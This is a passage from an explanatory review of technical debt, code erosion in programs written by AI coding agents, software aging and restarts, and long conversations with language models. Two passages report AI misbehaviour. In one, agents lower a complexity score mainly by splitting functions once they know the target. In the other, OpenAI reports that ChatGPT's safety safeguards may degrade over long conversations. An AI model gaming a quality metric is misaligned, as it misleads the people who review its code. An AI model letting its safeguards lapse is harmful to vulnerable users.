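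The review also gives a formula for deciding whether to wait, which subtracts today's ratio from the ratio at a later date, counting only the interest still to come at that date. If the team waits for ten changes, it will have spent five days on interest and have 15 left to save, so the later ratio is 10/15, or 0.67. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.17. The review says a negative result means that waiting is worse, but it has the sign backwards. The later ratio is higher here because the same repair saves less after the wait, so a positive result favours repairing now.

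Both calculations assume that the saving per change stays the same. *Identifying and quantifying architectural debt* (2016) describes a method that fits curves to the maintenance effort spent on groups of connected files. The extra effort caused by the debt can grow at a constant, rising or falling rate, or fluctuate. If the half-day saved in the example grew by 5% with every change, the repair would recover the time spent on it after 15 changes instead of 20.

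The same arithmetic can be used to find a "breaking point", when the accumulated interest has used up the effort that a team saved by not repairing the code. Ampatzoglou, Michailidis and colleagues calculated breaking points for modules in industrial software and found that they agreed closely with experts' opinions about which modules were sustainable. However, this comparison used opinions rather than hours worked, and the experts may have looked at the same signs of trouble that the calculation used.

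Every version of the rule depends on guessing which parts of a program people will change. *Quantifying TD Interest*, by Arvanitou, Argyriadou and colleagues, lists this among the reasons why estimates of interest remain "rather vague". Researchers have also not agreed on what to estimate. In *Quantifying Technical Debt*, Perera, Tempero and colleagues (2023) found that some methods count bad patterns, some compare the program with an ideal one and others calculate the return on a repair. They could not tell whether these methods measure the same thing.

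### Whether the warnings predict faults or delays

An estimate of principal based on rule violations is only useful if the violations do harm. Borg and colleagues summarise several studies of "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design, such as a class that does far too much. Li and Shatnawi found that three smells were associated with more faults in three versions of Eclipse, a program for writing software. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in 18 releases from the Apache Commons project.

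The evidence about effort is more mixed. Lenarduzzi and colleagues found no sign that SonarQube violations affected how long projects took to resolve issues (recorded requests for a fix or a feature). They measured from the day somebody filed the request, so their figures include time spent waiting for someone to start work, which has little to do with the code.

In a better-controlled study, Sjøberg and colleagues hired six developers to do maintenance tasks on four Java systems that did the same job, so differences in effort were less likely to come from one system having a harder job. The twelve code smells they studied had limited effects on effort, and they recommended keeping code small instead. Soh and colleagues later divided the same developers' work into reading, editing, searching and navigating, and found that smells did more harm than file size during editing and navigating.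 Both conclusions are uncertain because they come from the same six developers.

### Code Red and its follow-up

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) examined 39 commercial codebases containing 30,737 files. A tool called CodeScene gave each file a Code Health score from 1 to 10, based on code smells and other signs of complexity. Files that score 8 or more are "healthy", files below 4 are "alert", and the rest are "warning". For each file, Tornhill and Borg counted the faults reported over six to twelve months and estimated how long developers took to resolve each issue.

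| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Average faults per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time per issue | 130 hours | 232 hours | 292 hours |
| Average longest time for an issue | 252 hours | 567 hours | 2,166 hours |

Files rated Alert had about 15 times as many faults as healthy ones, and issues in them took 124% longer to resolve. Tornhill and Borg concluded that better code could bring "twice the development speed".

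The times measure elapsed time rather than hours of work. They run from when a developer marks an issue as in progress to the last commit for that issue, so they presumably include nights, weekends and other jobs. If a commit changes five files, each file gets the full time. The longest times are also misleading, because a file with many issues is more likely to have had a very slow one, even if its typical issue takes no longer. Alert files had more faults, and so probably more issues.

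Judging by the averages, if all the warning and alert files matched the healthy ones, total faults would fall by about 30% and the average time per issue by about 9%. The second figure is probably too low, since it gives a file that developers change constantly the same weight as one they changed once. But it is far from a doubling of speed, because only 350 files were in the worst group.

Both researchers have ties to CodeScene, the company behind the score. Tornhill works there, and Borg, who was at a research institute and Lund University in 2022, was also listed there by 2024. The score's formula is proprietary, and the company's staff chose the cut-offs. CodeScene's customers owned all the codebases, and Tornhill and Borg say they cannot disclose how they chose them. They published the anonymised data, so other researchers can check the calculations but not whether the selection was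 fair.

Even with a perfect sample, it would be unclear what causes what. Poor code may lead to faults, but faults can also lead to poor code, because programmers often fix them with special cases like the Acme patch. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge this possibility. It is a serious concern because the 2024 follow-up used each file's score at its most recent commit, after programmers had made most of the repairs that the score is supposed to explain. A difficult task could also cause both. A file that calculates sales tax for forty countries would probably be complicated, slow to change and prone to faults however well somebody wrote it.

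In the follow-up, Borg and colleagues added 40 more projects, for a total of 79 projects and 46,211 files, and fitted curves relating score to outcome. The score explained 3.8% of the variation in faults between files and 0.6% of the variation in time. They did not have file sizes, so they could not check whether low-scoring files had more faults simply because they were longer.

In the first study, Tornhill and Borg reported a correlation of −0.58 between score and average time per issue, which would explain about a third of the variation. The larger dataset includes the same 39 projects, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The later result is probably the better guide to individual files. A weak relationship across files can still produce a real difference between group averages, but it makes the score a poor predictor of how much time a particular repair will save.

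Borg and colleagues' main claim is that the returns from improving code get larger near the top of the quality scale. They assume that a team's output is inversely proportional to the time per issue, and that the share of time lost to unplanned work is proportional to the number of faults. Suppose a team loses a quarter of its time to unplanned work. If better code cut the time per issue by 10% and the faults by 20%, its output would rise by about 19%. But the claim of larger returns near the top depends on the shape of the fitted curves, and the evidence for any particular shape is weak. A straight line explained 3.2% of the variation in faults and 0.5% of the variation in time, almost as much as the curves did. Oddly, the curve for time also shows the very worst files taking less time per issue than slightly better ones. Borg and colleagues suggest that developers may rush when code is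 already terrible.

Newer work has focused on statistical methods. Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict a program's debt from its history. They found that earlier research often ignored the order of commits, treated related observations as independent, and let large projects dominate pooled samples. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the second fault in their own study, since a commit often changes several files. They also pooled files from all 79 projects, so the third fault may apply as well.

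An experiment avoids most of these problems, because the researchers decide who works on which code. Levén and colleagues asked 29 developers to extend software with either a lot of existing debt or a little. The developers added more new debt, as measured by SonarQube, when the software already had a lot. This is good evidence that debt encourages more debt, at least of the kind that tools detect. It does not show how much the existing debt slowed the developers down.

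### Asking developers

Another approach is to ask developers how much time they lose. Tornhill and Borg cite three results. Besker and colleagues had developers report their wasted time over a period and found an average of 23%. Their earlier study, based on a survey and 32 interviews, found 36%. A white paper by the payments company Stripe estimated 42%.

In a 40-hour week, these figures come to about 9, 14 and 17 hours. The lowest and highest differ by a full working day, so none is precise enough for a company to work out what its debt costs. To answer the surveys, developers have to estimate how long a job would have taken in better code, and those who are annoyed with a program may overestimate the time they lost. The surveys are better evidence that debt is a common and substantial burden than of how large it is.

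Google has tried to measure technical debt. Jaspan and Green (2023), in *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt*, report that the company has asked its engineers every quarter since 2018 how much "unnecessary complexity and technical debt" hinders them. From the answers they identified ten types of debt, including missing documentation, poor tests, abandoned code and unfinished migrations between technologies.

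A survey detects debt only once it has become bad enough to notice, so Jaspan and Green looked for earlier signs in the company's records. They tested 117 metrics for three types of debt, which were degraded code, teams that lacked expertise, and migrations that were needed or under way. The metrics included the number of TODO comments, the share of code written by people who had left the team, and the number of bug reports that mentioned migration.

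No single metric predicted what the engineers reported. Linear models explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers. A more flexible model, which combined the metrics in many decision trees, was right more than 80% of the time when it flagged a problem, but it found only 10% to 25% of the problems that engineers reported.

Jaspan and Green suggest that such metrics may not exist for some types of debt, because engineers compare the present program with a better one they imagine. Their example is a program written entirely in Python 2, an old version of a programming language. If nothing better is available and nobody is pressing for a change, the program has no debt from using Python 2. Once everyone prefers Python 3, the program needs a migration, although its code has not changed. A tool could measure this debt by counting Python 2 files, but only after a person had decided that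 the program should move to Python 3. Jaspan and Green's view is close to Cunningham's later account of debt as the gap between a program and what its programmers now understand.

The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and a simpler one, the small number of survey answers, may account for part of the result. Google invites a third of its engineers to each survey and about a third of those reply, so a team of 100 provides around ten answers. These would be hard to predict even from good metrics. Jaspan and Green also used only existing metrics and covered only three of the ten types of debt.

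Google still relies on the survey. Since the company began offering courses, better tools and a framework for managing debt, the share of engineers who feel at least moderately hindered by it has fallen substantially, the largest shift in five years of surveys. There was no comparison group, and engineers judge their code against an imagined alternative, which may have changed. Still, a large fall in complaints is valuable, and none of the 117 metrics could have measured it.

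## When AI agents maintain their own code

AI agents make it easier to measure the extra work that technical debt causes. An agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs until it finishes a task. Researchers can give an agent the same task on two versions of a program, and it will not remember the first attempt when it starts the second. Agents can also write a program and extend it several times in a day, so researchers can watch its structure change without waiting years.

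### Extending the same program repeatedly

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, released in March 2026 and later revised) tested 15 AI models on 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. The specification describes only what the program must do for its users, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and then build on that choice.

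In one problem, an agent writes a tool that searches source code. The tool only has to handle Python files at the first checkpoint, but must also handle JavaScript and C++ at the second, and Go, Rust and Java by the fifth. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic throughout the program has to rewrite much of it later.

No agent passed every test for any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint.

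### The erosion score

Orlanski and colleagues measure structure with an erosion score, which is the share of a program's complexity in functions whose cyclomatic complexity is above 10. This differs from architectural erosion, which concerns violations of the intended design. Each function has a "mass" that depends mostly on its branching and partly on its length:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

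erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the online shop's software has only three functions, and programmers have patched several contracts into the postage function:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print receipt | 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Check address | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Work out postage | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only the postage function has a complexity above 10, so the erosion score is 72/108, or 0.67. Another patch like Acme's would add two lines and raise the function's complexity to 14 and the score to 0.71. If a programmer instead split the original postage function into two 18-line functions, with complexities of 7 and 6, the score would drop to zero, although the program would still have all its branches.

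Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Unlike that count, the erosion score does not rise just because the program grows.

In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The program accepted seven options, and users could type each one in two ways. The model wrote separate code for all 14 cases instead of one shared routine.

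### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same score for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 randomly chosen commits from each. The human projects averaged 0.34 and the agents' programs 0.68. The agents' scores also rose about five times as fast, by 0.0264 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.0053 between sampled commits for the human projects. Erosion increased in 53% of the human projects, though this figure covers only 196 of them.

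The comparison of speeds is much weaker than the comparison of levels. A checkpoint adds a batch of features to a program that the agent began recently, while two sampled commits may be months apart or differ by a few lines. Young programs may also erode faster regardless of who writes them. In the Java projects that Torres and colleagues studied, for example, entropy rose mainly in the early years. A fairer test would have people write the same 36 programs under the same conditions.

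The level of erosion also depends on the model, so high erosion is not a fixed property of code that agents write. It fell from 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

### Prompts and complexity reports

Orlanski and colleagues also tried better instructions on three OpenAI models. One prompt told the agent to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, and another told it to plan before coding. With the first prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The programs generally started better and then got worse at about the same rate as without the new prompts. GPT 5.4 was an exception, as its code improved over the run with the first prompt.

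A better start still helps. Orlanski and colleagues put the average decline with the prompts at 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, a program would take more than 20 checkpoints to lose a 28-point head start, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

More frequent feedback worked better. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on 35 of the same problems. Whenever an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same general advice after each change, but no measurements.

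| Model | Final erosion, advice only | Change from adding complexity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |

When agents received the reports, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The reports had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed, although one analysis suggested a small loss when agents also received reports on untested code.

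Agents achieved much of this by splitting functions, as in the postage example. When Chapados and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Still, when they read 20 of the largest reductions, 17 had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. The total number of branches in those three models' programs also fell, by about 15% with complexity reports alone. Agents that know the target will aim for it, so a score near zero overstates how much simpler the code became.

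These results fit the exception for clean-up in Lehman's law. They also show that newer models still have the problem without help. Without any messages, the four models would have ended at roughly 0.4 to 0.8. All four are smaller, cheaper models, and results for the newest flagship models are missing. In October 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, run by Snorkel AI, a funder of the benchmark, were still GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7.

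### The same task from two histories

Erosion matters to a maintainer only if it makes later changes harder. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and a weak correlation with its cost (0.167). Lines of code correlated much more strongly with cost (0.502). This is similar to Shepperd's earlier criticism of complexity measures.

Those correlations cannot separate the effects of bad code from those of difficult tasks. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that can separate them. It uses 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Tests with five coding systems and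 two models gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. Chance differences between runs do not explain this, because the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction on the first task, where both versions were identical. The gap also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's starting code still passed the tests from earlier tasks.

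| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Difference in solving the new task | Difference if all earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

Where the earlier tests passed, the disadvantage disappeared. After Pan and colleagues also removed 28 tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved or that they could not check, the difference was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

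A task from a library for reading code patches shows how failures spread. The agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code was short and simple, but it dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent reused this faulty method in another function and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' version.

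The result has two important limits. The agents could not see the tests, so they had little chance to notice what they had broken, whereas real projects normally keep tests with the code and run them after each change. The code that passed all earlier tests also came disproportionately from easy sequences. When agents started from the developers' code instead, they fully succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks that followed in those sequences, against 23.7% of the other later tasks. The disadvantage may therefore not vanish on harder work.

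In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite functions from existing projects and kept only the versions that passed the projects' tests. They then gave an agent a follow-on task in code containing either the agent's version or the human one. Agents did worse with the agent's version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Cyclomatic complexity did not help explain which version agents did better with. A better predictor was whether the agent's code handled invalid input or errors differently from the human code, for example by returning an empty value where the human code would have stopped with an error.

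The four models in this study were older, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and may have seen the public human code during training, which would favour the human code. But the study tests inherited code more directly than SWE-Maintain, where 39% of the later tasks involved no file that the developers had changed earlier in the sequence. Passing the existing tests therefore seems to be good but incomplete protection, because the tests do not cover everything that later code will rely on.

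### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

SlopCodeBench measures the structure of programs that agents wrote entirely, while SWE-Maintain measures success on the next task in programs that people mostly wrote. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines, and the median developer patch changes 17. If the agents' patches are of similar size, an agent has written only about 2% of the code by the third task. That is too little to show what happens when an agent has been adding tangled code for years.

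Success rates may also miss the interest on technical debt, because an agent might finish a task in messy code but do more work along the way. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of programs that behaved the same, with one program in each pair much cleaner than the other, and ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. It passed about as often on both versions, but on the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

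Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they used its warnings to define cleanliness. Even so, they found a modest effect. In one pair, the messy version had 2,825 warnings and the clean one 94, yet the average saving across all pairs was less than a tenth. Pan and colleagues found that when agents solved a task from both versions, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own history, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

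Agents that extend their own programs without regular checks very probably make the code more tangled. So far, tangled code seems to create some extra work for the next agent, while wrong or subtly changed behaviour seems more likely to make it fail. Nobody has run a paired test over dozens of changes to a large program, where Lehman's law would predict the most trouble. The tests also leave out the agents' human supervisors, whose cognitive debt may grow even while the agents keep succeeding.

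### Projects that adopted AI tools

Studies of real projects cover longer periods, but with less control. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports that open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, had faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term. Complexity and warnings increased slightly less in projects that adopted Cursor after it gained an agent, though better models or a different mix of projects could explain that.

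*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) looks at projects before and after they adopted coding agents and compares them with projects that did not, adjusting for size and other factors. It uses SonarQube's measure of cognitive complexity, which is similar to cyclomatic complexity but adds a penalty for nesting.

| Change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
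| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| SonarQube warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

The projects that already used AI editors grew more complex without any detectable gain in speed. However, teams choose when to adopt agents, and a team that adopts them just before adding many new features would see complexity rise anyway.

Broader trends are harder to attribute to AI. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the company GitClear of 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024, which found more duplication and less reuse. Orlanski and colleagues compared commits before and after January 2024 in 321 projects. Erosion had risen in 59% of them, but the median increase was 0.014, far less than the gap between human projects and the agents' programs.

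How a team sets up its agents may also affect code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) looks at the instruction files and other AI configuration that teams keep alongside their code. After projects adopted agents, cognitive complexity rose by 52.7% in those with the least configuration and by 26.7% in those with more. Warnings rose by 24.1% and 14.0% respectively, but the projects with the least configuration already had a worse trend in warnings before they adopted agents. Teams that write careful instructions may also review code more carefully, so the files may explain only part of the difference.

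## Programs that wear out while running, and the restart as a cure

Runtime aging, unlike tangled code, goes away when somebody restarts the program.

The memory leak described earlier is the best-known cause, and Castelli, Harper and colleagues list several others in *Proactive management of software aging*. A program may lock a file while changing it and then fail to release the lock, so every other program that needs the file has to wait. Free memory can break into scattered pieces, so a server with 100 megabytes free in one-megabyte pieces cannot supply a single ten-megabyte block. Small rounding errors can add up in a running total, and a counter can reach the largest number it can hold.

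*A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (Cotroneo, Iannillo and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1998 study of nine networked Unix workstations in which aging caused 33% of the failures. With so few machines, the exact share means little. Later studies of servers and cloud software also found that memory was usually the first resource to run out.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

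On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery, a radar with missile launchers, was defending the nearby air base but did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's auditors, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detects a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then ignores everything outside that area. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into a form that allows fractions, with only 24 binary digits to work with. GAO does not spell out the conversion, but its figures fit the usual explanation, which is that the computer multiplied the count by one tenth. One tenth has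 no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. Cutting it short loses about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the error is

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

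The distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat higher than GAO's figure for a Scud. At GAO's speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres.

Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and the battery would lose its target at 50%, so the limit was about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that nobody ran a battery that long, because the Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

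The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on the 26th, a day too late. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero. Castelli and colleagues suggest that the operators could have prevented the deaths by following advice to restart every eight hours. GAO's account does not support this, because the Army's warning of 21 February mentioned only "very long run times" and gave no number of hours.

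### The Boeing 787's generator controllers

Boeing found a similar fault in laboratory tests, before it caused an accident. Each main generator on the 787 has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which makes the unit shut down into a safe mode. If an airline switched on all four units at the same time, they would also shut down at the same time, and the airplane would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an urgent directive about the fault (Federal Register, 2015).

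The directive does not give the counter's size, but 248 days is what one would expect from a common design. A signed 32-bit counter has room for 2^31, or 2,147,483,648, steps. If it counts hundredths of a second, it runs out after 21,474,836 seconds, and

21,474,836 / 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 248.6 days

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the airplane's electrical power at least every 120 days. An airline that missed one power-down would still have reached the next, at 240 days, in time.

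A restart was a much safer remedy here than at Dhahran, because the limit was known exactly and an airplane spends a lot of time on the ground. It was still temporary, since FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required airlines to install corrected software, after which they could stop the power-downs. The FAA estimated labour at $85 for each power-down and $425 for the new software. In technical debt terms, the $425 is the principal and the $85 every 120 days is the interest, so the new software pays for itself after 600 days, though some airplanes first needed other updates costing up to $1,360 in labour.

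### The four-state model

Most aging programs have no exact deadline like the 787's, so their owners have to decide how often to restart them. Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs named the practice and gave it its first mathematical model in *Software rejuvenation* (1995). *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, by Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, restates the model with four states. A program starts out robust and after a while becomes failure-probable, meaning that it still works but could now fail. Then either it fails and somebody repairs it, or its owner restarts it first. Both repair and restart return it to the robust state.

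Suppose the program stays robust for *T* hours on average. Once it is failure-probable, it fails at a constant rate of *f* per hour, and the owner restarts it at a rate of *r* per hour. A repair takes *D* hours on average and a restart takes *R*. The program then stays failure-probable for 1/(*f* + *r*) hours on average. A share *f*/(*f* + *r*) of these periods ends in failure, and the rest end in a restart. One full cycle therefore takes, on average,

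T + 1/(f + r) + D × f/(f + r) + R × r/(f + r) hours

The long-run share of time in each state is that state's term divided by the whole sum. Multiplying everything by (*f* + *r*) makes the shares easier to read:

| State | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Robust | T(f + r) / S |
| Failure-probable | 1 / S |
| Failed | fD / S |
| Restarting | rR / S |

S = 1 + f(T + D) + r(T + R)

If an hour of failure costs *p* and an hour of restarting costs *q*, the average cost per hour is

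(pfD + qRr) / (1 + f(T + D) + r(T + R))

The owner can choose only *r*. The numerator and denominator are both linear in *r*, so the cost has the form (A + Br)/(E + Gr). Its slope always has the same sign as BE − AG, which does not depend on *r*. As *r* increases, the cost therefore always rises, always falls or, by coincidence, stays flat. The best policy is either never to restart or to restart as soon as the program becomes failure-probable.

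This happens because the failure rate is constant. A program that has been failure-probable for a month is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that became so a minute ago. So if a restart is worthwhile now, it was already worthwhile when the program became failure-probable.

Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, in *Software Rejuvenation*, supply some plausible numbers. For each server in a group, they assumed an average of 240 hours in the robust state and 720 hours from there to failure, with repairs taking 30 minutes and restarts ten. They priced failures at $5,000 an hour and planned restarts at $250. A single server running all year would then have these results:

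| When the owner restarts | Hours failed | Hours restarting | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.56 | 0 | $22,800 |
| 720 hours after it becomes failure-probable, on average | 3.65 | 1.22 | $18,500 |
| As soon as it becomes failure-probable | 0 | 6.08 | $1,520 |

Restarting this server raises its total downtime from 4.56 hours to 6.08, so an owner who cares only about downtime should never do it. An owner who pays those prices should restart at once, and a policy between these two is never the best.

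### Rising failure rates and fixed schedules

A server that is nearly out of memory is more likely to crash than one that has just begun to leak. Dohi and colleagues proved that if the failure rate rises with time, there can be one best time to restart, after some delay. If the failure rate falls with time, the best choice is either to restart at once or never to restart. As an extreme case of a rising rate, suppose a leak always crashes the same server exactly 720 hours after it starts. Restarting just before then causes only 1.5 hours of downtime a year and costs about $380, which is better than restarting at once or never restarting.

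Owners usually can't see when a program becomes failure-probable, so Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, modelled restarts at fixed intervals, counted from the last start. There can be a best interval even if the rates of becoming failure-probable and of then failing are both constant. A freshly started program is almost certainly robust, so its risk of failing starts near zero and rises as it becomes more likely to have become failure-probable.

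The best interval between restarts also depends on what happens to the work during a restart. In Trivedi and Vaidyanathan's calculations for groups of servers, the best interval was about 100 hours with one spare server to take over and about one hour with two. *Understanding Container-based Services under Software Aging* (Bai, Chang and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of model to cloud services, without assuming that rates are constant or that a spare is always available.

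### Measured gains

Restarts are common in practice. According to Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, AT&T used them for its billing software, and the Apache web server replaces its worker processes after they have handled a set number of requests. IBM sold a tool that monitored resources such as memory, estimated when they would run out and restarted servers before that happened.

The best-known estimates of how much restarts help come from models. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan calculated that, with one spare, scheduled restarts would cut downtime by 26% and restarts triggered by predicted failures would cut it by 62%. The second figure assumes that 90% of failures can be predicted.

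Cotroneo and colleagues slowed the decline in an Android phone's performance without restarting it. They changed its operating system to empty six lists of disposable data, such as old log messages, every hour. Over seven-hour tests, the time that apps took to open grew 46% more slowly on average. They estimated that it would take 87% longer, on average, for an app's opening time to increase by 200 milliseconds. One of the seven screens they measured improved by 278%, which pulls up that average, and the median gain was 58%. The workload was deliberately heavy, so ordinary users would probably notice less.

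Lou, Chen and colleagues (2022) report a larger result in *RESIN*, a 41-fold fall in virtual-machine reboots caused by low memory on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. RESIN is a complete system for dealing with memory leaks, so restarts alone do not explain the fall.

### Servers that run language models

The programs that run AI models age too. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran the same small language model in six set-ups for 36 hours each, with a constant stream of requests. Memory use rose slowly in all six. The three main set-ups leaked 1.8, 31 and 157 kilobytes per hour. Because the model was identical, they concluded that the leaks came from the software around it.

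The leaks were tiny. At 157 kilobytes an hour, a server would take more than 11 years to lose 16 gigabytes. Users would not have noticed a slowdown in any of the runs. Each set-up had only one run, and the margins of error are wide (0.7 to 23.8 kilobytes for the slowest leak), so the ranking of the set-ups is less certain than the existence of leaks. Two set-ups ran the same simple server at different loads, and it leaked more at the lighter load, which suggests that the leak depended more on elapsed time than on the number of requests.

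Programs written by language models also age. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, ran four of them under long workloads and found that memory use rose in all four. This doesn't show that they age faster than programs written by people.

### What a restart cannot repair

Dohi and colleagues note that the fault is still in the code after a restart. The 787's counter started counting towards the same limit again after every power-down. A restart does not help with design aging or with a fault that the same input triggers every time, such as the free delivery for Acme if a programmer had coded it wrongly. If a program has saved corrupted data to disk, it will read the same data after a restart.

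Castelli and colleagues defend restarts on practical grounds. Nobody can test a large program completely, and companies are in a hurry to release, so some faults will always reach users. This is a good argument for restarting, but it holds only while the program is used as it was before. The Patriot's rounding error, for example, was harmless as long as crews moved the battery every few hours.

### Long conversations with a language model

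In AI models, the closest thing to runtime aging can happen over a long conversation. A model's weights do not change while people talk to it, but for each reply it processes the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. That text builds up like leaked memory, and a new session clears it.

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. In October 2025 the company estimated that its newer models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on difficult cases it had chosen itself.

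Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured a related loss of ability in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then build on their wrong guesses. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single new message, the models recovered about 95% of their original performance, which is good evidence that a fresh start helps.

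The experiment is weaker evidence of gradual wear. Splitting a task over just two turns caused most of the loss, and the conversations were short, so it mainly shows that models recover badly from an early mistake. The models tested are also old now, and newer ones may do better.

A new session has the same limits as any other restart. The user loses whatever was useful in the old conversation, and pasting all of it into the new one brings the mistakes back too. The weakness is in the weights, so the next long conversation can go wrong in the same way. Only further training can change that, and training also makes other lasting changes.

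## Software that stayed small and reliable

A few programs have largely escaped the decline that Parnas and Lehman described. Two of the best documented are qmail, which delivers email, and TeX, which typesets documents, especially mathematical ones. Both stopped gaining features decades ago. The database engine SQLite has kept growing and relies on testing to stay reliable.

### qmail and the case for less code

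Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, began writing qmail in 1995 because he was tired of security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail program. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he gave three ways to make software more secure: make fewer mistakes per line, write fewer lines, and reduce the amount of code users have to trust.

The last version of qmail, from June 1998, had 124,540 words of code, counting each name or punctuation mark as roughly one word. A Sendmail version from the month before had 232,188. Bernstein knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds.

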